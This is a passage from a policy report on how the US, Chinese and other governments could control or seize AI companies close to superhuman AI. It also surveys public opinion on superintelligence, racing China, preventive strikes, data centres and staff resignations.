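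The government could be patient because the companies had come to it. It would have been in a much weaker position if a company had kept the discovery to itself, because only that company could use the models that contained the evidence.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until the state approves it. The June order states that it creates no such requirement, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create one without existing legal authority or a new law. Yet two companies released their best models only when officials allowed it and only to recipients they approved. VandeHei also says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, more than the public knew about.

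Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. He argues that no single step created it, but that after the action against Anthropic every developer knows what may happen if it refuses a voluntary request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June. In October, Conner pointed out in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026), that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

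Conner is right about releases by the largest American developers. But the system lacks the published criteria and clear appeals process that a company could expect from ordinary licensing. It also controls when a company may sell a model, but leaves the company free to build one and use it privately.

Because the system is secret, it protects the government from companies better than it protects the public from the government. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These checks would provide the independent oversight that Davidson and his colleagues consider essential.

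In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, days after announcing that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. The executive branch is therefore gaining control over the companies, and the president is the person best placed to misuse that control.

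### What home and foreign governments could do

The table compares what governments could do about a company close to superhuman AI, from the least to the most intrusive.

| Tool | The United States, with an American company | China, with a Chinese company | Any government, with a foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early testing by agreement | Security assessments and a legal duty to help intelligence work | Whatever the company and its home government allow |
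| Licensing | Export controls on particular models, but no general licence without a law | Conditions on services offered to the public | Can ban the product at home, but not its development abroad |
| Contracts | Can buy from the company or exclude it | Can buy, invest and use the Party's presence in the company | Can buy if the home government permits it |
| Compelled production | Can demand priority for its orders under emergency laws | Can apply strong legal and political pressure | Has power only over suppliers and sites on its territory |
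| Nationalisation | Would probably need Congress, and would have to pay | Faces few independent checks | Can seize local offices and data centres |

Compelling a company to produce what the government wants is the least certain American option. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents require companies to put government orders first, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. The act is well suited to getting more of something a company already sells, but it is much less clear that officials could use it to make a company remove safeguards or train a different kind of AI.

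American presidents have taken over private industries before, with mixed results. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had already passed, and the government ran them until 1920. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. After the Second World War, Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing material for atomic bombs. Congress could do something similar for AI, but perhaps not within the few months that a sudden breakthrough might allow.

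The government could also buy part of a company. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. A stake that small would not let officials direct an AI laboratory, but the Intel purchase shows that an administration hostile to regulation can be willing to own part of a strategic business.

A government would gain more from taking over the company after the AI exists than before. An unfinished project depends on researchers, who can resign and whom the government cannot force to keep working. Once the AI can do their jobs, whoever has the weights and enough chips needs far fewer researchers. That gives officials a reason to wait, but waiting also gives a disloyal company time to prepare.

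China can control its companies with less regard for the courts. Its 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and since 2023 many public AI services have needed a security assessment. In November 2020 regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. The Communist Party worries about losing power to AI, so it would be unlikely to leave a superhuman one under private control. But officials would still have to understand what a laboratory had built, and executives might be slow to tell them for fear of being treated as Ant Group was.

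Foreign governments have much less influence over an American company. Britain has more than most, because Google DeepMind is based in London and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before its launch. The Netherlands has some through ASML's chipmaking machines. China can restrict rare earths, but it cannot inspect an American laboratory or replace its management. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the same limit on Washington, whose voluntary framework depends on cooperation it cannot expect from Chinese laboratories. A government that cannot regulate the holder can only bargain, restrict, steal or use force, so a private American AI that Washington could handle through law would be a military problem for Beijing.

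### Whether a takeover would calm rivals

Chinese analysts treated AlphaGo as a sign of American state power in 2016, and they now have stronger reasons to see American companies' AI that way. An order from Washington shut off Anthropic's models worldwide in one evening, and the NSA judges which new models need review. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, called the order an expression of "the grip the US can exert on any AI lab".

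Washington has shown that it can stop a company from selling a model, but its court fight with Anthropic suggests that gaining the power to direct what a model does can take longer, even for the Department of War. In peacetime a rival might notice this limit on Washington's control and try to exploit it by courting the company or its foreign staff. In a crisis the rival would probably assume that the American government could use the system whenever it wanted, because underestimating that power could be disastrous.

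A formal takeover could partly reassure a rival. Governments have embassies, crisis channels and long experience of deterring one another, and nobody has negotiated a treaty with an AI company. If executives were planning to use the system for themselves, China would have good reason to prefer that American officials stop them. A government in full control could also promise inspections or limits on the company's behalf.

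A government takeover of the company would alarm rival governments because it would turn a product that people around the world could buy into a government programme, probably a secret one. Rivals would lose what they now learn from published research and paid subscriptions. Delaney argues that China would expect to be disempowered if America alone had superintelligence, and a takeover would make that situation easier to imagine.

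A government takeover would also be a public event in a competition that otherwise has few clear thresholds. Arnold and others doubt that outsiders could recognise a bid for dominance from a training run, but outsiders would almost certainly notice soldiers guarding a laboratory or Congress voting to buy one. Rivals might take this as the sign of a bid for dominance they had been waiting for, even if Washington had acted only because it distrusted the company.

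The takeover could make a bargain easier if the government then opened the project to foreign inspectors or agreed to limits. Rivals would have more reason to steal or sabotage the system if the government merged the leading laboratories and classified their work. So far, the American government has tended towards secrecy. The administration has hidden the framework even from its own public, much of which distrusts the AI companies. It has not said whether allied governments may see the models, and it would be unlikely to show China more.

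The US government would probably avoid taking over the company as long as it cooperated. Early access, private requests and export controls are faster, cheaper and less alarming to foreigners than a takeover, and they worked in 2026. The government would have the strongest reason to seize a company that had hidden a superhuman AI or refused to obey, but by then it might be too late to do so safely.

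## Public opinion and public action

A government that seized an AI company, or went to war over a foreign one, would need its citizens to accept the decision or at least not obstruct it. The public could also pressure the government to stay out of a war, respond to a rival's lead, or stop a domestic company. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI, but only before any crisis.

### What Americans think of superhuman AI

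The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned one of the few polls that described superhuman AI to people before asking about it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described systems that far outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty percent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop such AI, and another 34 percent would allow it only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16 percent were content with normal commercial development or the fastest possible progress.

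A controllable superhuman AI would seem to meet the condition set by the 34 percent. If all of them accepted the proof of control, opposition would fall from 64 to 30 percent. But 65 percent of respondents also thought the concentration of power in whoever created the technology was a good reason not to develop it, and 66 percent said the same about losing control. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about AI agents doing so on their own. Many people would therefore still be afraid of an AI that did exactly what its holder wanted.

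Most Americans also want AI to advance more slowly. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

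Support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which studies AI regulation and polls the public about it, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred the same ban to mandatory safety standards.

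In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentioned no drawbacks.

### Racing China and dealing with it

Americans like the idea of leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public shared the White House's determination to win, and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found a milder form of this sentiment. But most people choose caution when pollsters ask them to weigh leading against safety, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), written for Fox News, and Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind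 China)*, written for the polling company Change Research.

| Survey | People surveyed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | Importance of American leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% answered 6 or more, including 37% who answered 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Importance of American leadership | 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
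| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |

Pew's survey also gives a rough idea of how Americans would react to a Chinese lead, because many of them think China already has one. Thirty-six percent said China was more advanced in AI, and only 12 percent said the United States was. Three months later, only 8 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, which suggests that believing China is ahead is not enough to make people demand a faster race. However, people who think China makes better AI products may not imagine that it could use AI to dominate the United States.

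Reminding people of foreign competition can create a majority for matching a rival's weapon without creating one for racing ahead in AI generally. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted the fastest possible development then also rose by 14 points, but only to 33 percent.

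The conservative group also found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, though they may still support one. A 2018 survey experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found that many Americans saw no conflict between investing more in military AI and working with China to avoid an arms race. A president could probably win support for a deal with Beijing, but would have to convince voters that inspectors could catch cheating.

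### Control of the companies

Americans want the government to restrain AI companies but are less willing to let it commandeer them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62 percent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 percent preferred company-led ones. In February 2026, while the Department of War was trying to make Anthropic lift its limits on military use, pollsters asked 1,976 adults about the dispute. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that 35 percent supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 45 percent opposed it.

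Neither survey covered the seizure of a company that had a superhuman AI. Voters might want their government to take such a system away from executives, since 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. They do not trust politicians much either. Labow reported that 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

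### Opinion in China, Europe and Russia

Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But online panels in China include too many young, educated city dwellers to represent the whole country. The question also concerned everyday products, and someone who likes using a Chinese chatbot may still be alarmed by an American superintelligence.

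Chinese respondents may also hide views that could get them into trouble. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure this in a 2024 article in *The China Quarterly*. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Only half of them see the sensitive statement, and researchers compare the two groups' averages to estimate how many people agree with it. More than 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiments was only 50 to 70 percent. Opinions about chatbots are less dangerous to express, but people asked how Beijing should respond to an American breakthrough would be judging the Party's competence.

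Russian polls have the same problem. In 2022 Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub found that 68 percent of their Russian respondents supported the war in Ukraine when asked directly, but 53 percent did in a list experiment. Published Russian surveys on AI mostly cover trust and everyday use, so they are weak evidence of how Russians would want their government to treat a foreign superhuman AI.

Europeans can speak more freely, and they have doubts about both leading powers. In a 25-country survey that Pew Research Center published in October 2025, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Pew has since found that people in many countries view China more positively than the United States. Allied voters might not welcome an American superhuman AI, though a European government would be far more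 likely to demand access or guarantees than to attack.

Public feeling in China can still affect a crisis, but the government strongly influences whether people can express it openly. In 1999 the authorities allowed big protests after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they prevented similar protests and negotiated. If Chinese crowds demanded action against an American AI, Washington would have to work out whether Beijing was under pressure or only wanted to appear so.

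### Whether people would support a strike

The only known experiments on using force against a rival's AI are very small. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a forum post, 42 people from an online group interested in AI risk estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first read a story that cast them as the American president. A Chinese AI had begun improving itself rapidly, China planned to give it control of the country's armed forces, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Thirty-eight percent of this group authorised the strike.

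That is roughly 8 people out of 21, so in a larger sample of similar readers the share could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. The story also pushed readers towards a strike by ruling out further intelligence, including no adviser who disagreed, and not mentioning nuclear retaliation. Most still refused. Those who read the story also gave higher estimates for cooperation than those who did not, such as 28 percent compared with 23 percent for mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres.

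*Mikko's Shortform* describes a similar study of 40 Americans, in which 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorised a strike on China after an AI breakthrough. The sample is too small for either percentage to be precise, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real political divide. Both groups strongly agreed that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, though a reader replied that people would probably say that about anything.

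Larger experiments on nuclear weapons come closest to the question. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) studied whether Americans regard nuclear weapons as unthinkable. Respondents read about a terrorist laboratory that might be building a nuclear bomb, and chose whether to destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. Few preferred nuclear weapons when both were equally likely to work. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) reports that support grew sharply when the nuclear attack had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional one 70 percent, and grew further as the gap widened. Most of those who still chose conventional weapons worried about setting a dangerous precedent rather than objecting on moral grounds.

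For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran. Sixty percent approved of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons during a war, according to Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*.

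These studies suggest that Americans would judge a strike on a rival's data centres mainly by whether it would work and how many American lives would be lost or saved. Moral objections to attacking a civilian company abroad might not restrain them much. But the targets in these studies, terrorists and Iran, could not destroy American cities in return, whereas China and Russia could. Respondents in the second study were also choosing how to end a war already under way, not whether to start one with a preventive strike on an AI project.

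A 2019 survey on North Korea is a closer comparison, since North Korea does have nuclear weapons. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the polling company YouGov asked 3,000 Americans how their government should respond to a North Korean missile test. Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) reports that most people opposed a strike, whether conventional or nuclear. Many supporters did not change their minds when told that a strike would kill a million North Korean civilians. China could do the United States far more harm than North Korea could, so support for attacking it might well be lower.

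Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise the earlier nuclear experiments for using invented stories without real political stakes. In a real crisis, opposition politicians, generals and foreign leaders would argue in public about whether the danger justified a war. Opinion can also change greatly after a war. In 1945, 53.5 percent of Americans approved of dropping both atomic bombs on Japan, and another 22.7 percent wished the United States had quickly used many more, according to War on the Rocks. By 2015 those figures had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 percent. Peacetime polls may therefore understate how much the public would support force if it felt under attack.

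### The fight over data centres

The American public has had its clearest effect on AI through local planning decisions. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures in Ferguson (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Caltech researchers counted at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021 and more than 50 counties with bans, nearly all short-term.

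Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in a few months of 2026, while people's expectations of AI and their views on regulating it hardly changed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. The level of opposition is harder to establish than the trend. In June, 38 percent of respondents said they would support a data centre near their home and 34 percent would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that 75 percent of registered voters in another survey, in mid-August, opposed building one nearby. Attitudes probably did not change that much over the summer, so the wording and the choice of respondents must explain part of the difference.

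These campaigns are a poor guide to how people would react to a superhuman AI, because most opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. But they do show that appeals to national security have limited power. In June, 54 percent of voters thought new data centres were not worth the strain on local services, and 29 percent thought the country needed them for security and competition with China, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026).

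Local resistance would be more of a nuisance than a barrier to a company close to superhuman AI. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a company refused by one can apply to another. The $156 billion of blocked and delayed projects is also less than the $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. A national ban would be far more effective, but it would also do some of the damage to American AI that a Chinese saboteur might want to do, and it would not slow China at all.

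### Resignations, petitions and violence

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon, who gave up his shares to leave, told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

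An Associated Press story, carried by MPR News as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), made the resignation national news within a day. It had no obvious effect on broad opinion. Later that month, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Coxon's warning may have mattered more inside the industry. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), by early October even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Trump was resisting because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

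Petitions have attracted many more people but have not stopped any company. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed it. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that supporters ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress.

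A letter with fewer signatures may have more influence if a company needs the people who signed it. By August 2026, 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter about the pace of AI development, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!. In 2018, objections from thousands of Google employees led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Researchers who refused to finish a superhuman AI could likewise delay one laboratory until the AI could do their work, but a competitor or the government could carry on.

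A few opponents of AI have turned to violence. Ferguson mentions attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Attacks by individuals are very unlikely to stop a project with many sites and copies, and they give companies a reason to become more secretive and governments a reason to guard those companies. They would be especially dangerous during an international crisis. If extremists damaged a laboratory while Washington expected Chinese sabotage, officials might blame China before they knew who was responsible.

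### What the public could change

Leaders have to count public anger among the losses from a war. In the worked example of a preventive attack, a state expected to lose 1 from war. Attacking was worth 5 and waiting was worth 6.4 − 4.5q, where q is the rival's chance of success, so the state attacked if q was above about 0.31. If voters' anger raised the loss from war to 2, attacking would be worth 4 and waiting 6.4 − 5.4q, and the threshold would rise to 0.44. If voters instead imposed a penalty of 1 on a leader who let the rival succeed, the penalty would come a year later and so count for 0.9. Attacking would then be worth 5 and waiting 6.4 − 5.4q, and the threshold would fall to 0.26. Anger about war has the larger effect because a leader who attacks is sure to face it, whereas the rival's project might fail.

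Voters restrain a government best when it consults them before acting. In 2013 President Obama asked Congress to approve strikes on Syria after its government had used chemical weapons. Most Americans opposed the strikes, Congress was reluctant, and Obama accepted a plan to remove the weapons instead. In June 2025 President Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites without asking Congress. A CNN poll taken after the raid found that 56 percent of Americans disapproved.

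A government that feared a sudden AI breakthrough would have good reason to act in the second way. It might also prefer cyber sabotage, which voters might never hear about. Opposition to war could therefore push leaders to attack the rival's AI covertly rather than stop them from attacking it.

The public could also demand that their government respond to a rival's success. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower thought it changed little. But alarm in Congress and the press helped create a new space agency and a large education programme within a year. People wanted the United States to catch up, and there was no comparable demand to attack Soviet launch sites.

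The closest recent event in AI caused much less alarm among ordinary people. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its free chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores, as RAND noted. Americans would probably react differently if China announced a system that it kept to itself and could use against American networks, particularly if politicians described it as a national defeat. Gallup's results suggest that the usual response would then be to build the same kind of system.

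Demands to stop a domestic company have the most support in the polls but are the hardest to satisfy in time. The government showed with Anthropic in June 2026 that it can withdraw a model within hours, so it could act on such demands if it wanted to. But a company with a controllable superhuman AI would probably not announce it until after the public's best chance to object had passed, and a government that wanted the system for itself might help keep the secret. People inside the company would be the most likely to reveal it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans supported legal protection for employees of AI companies who do so.
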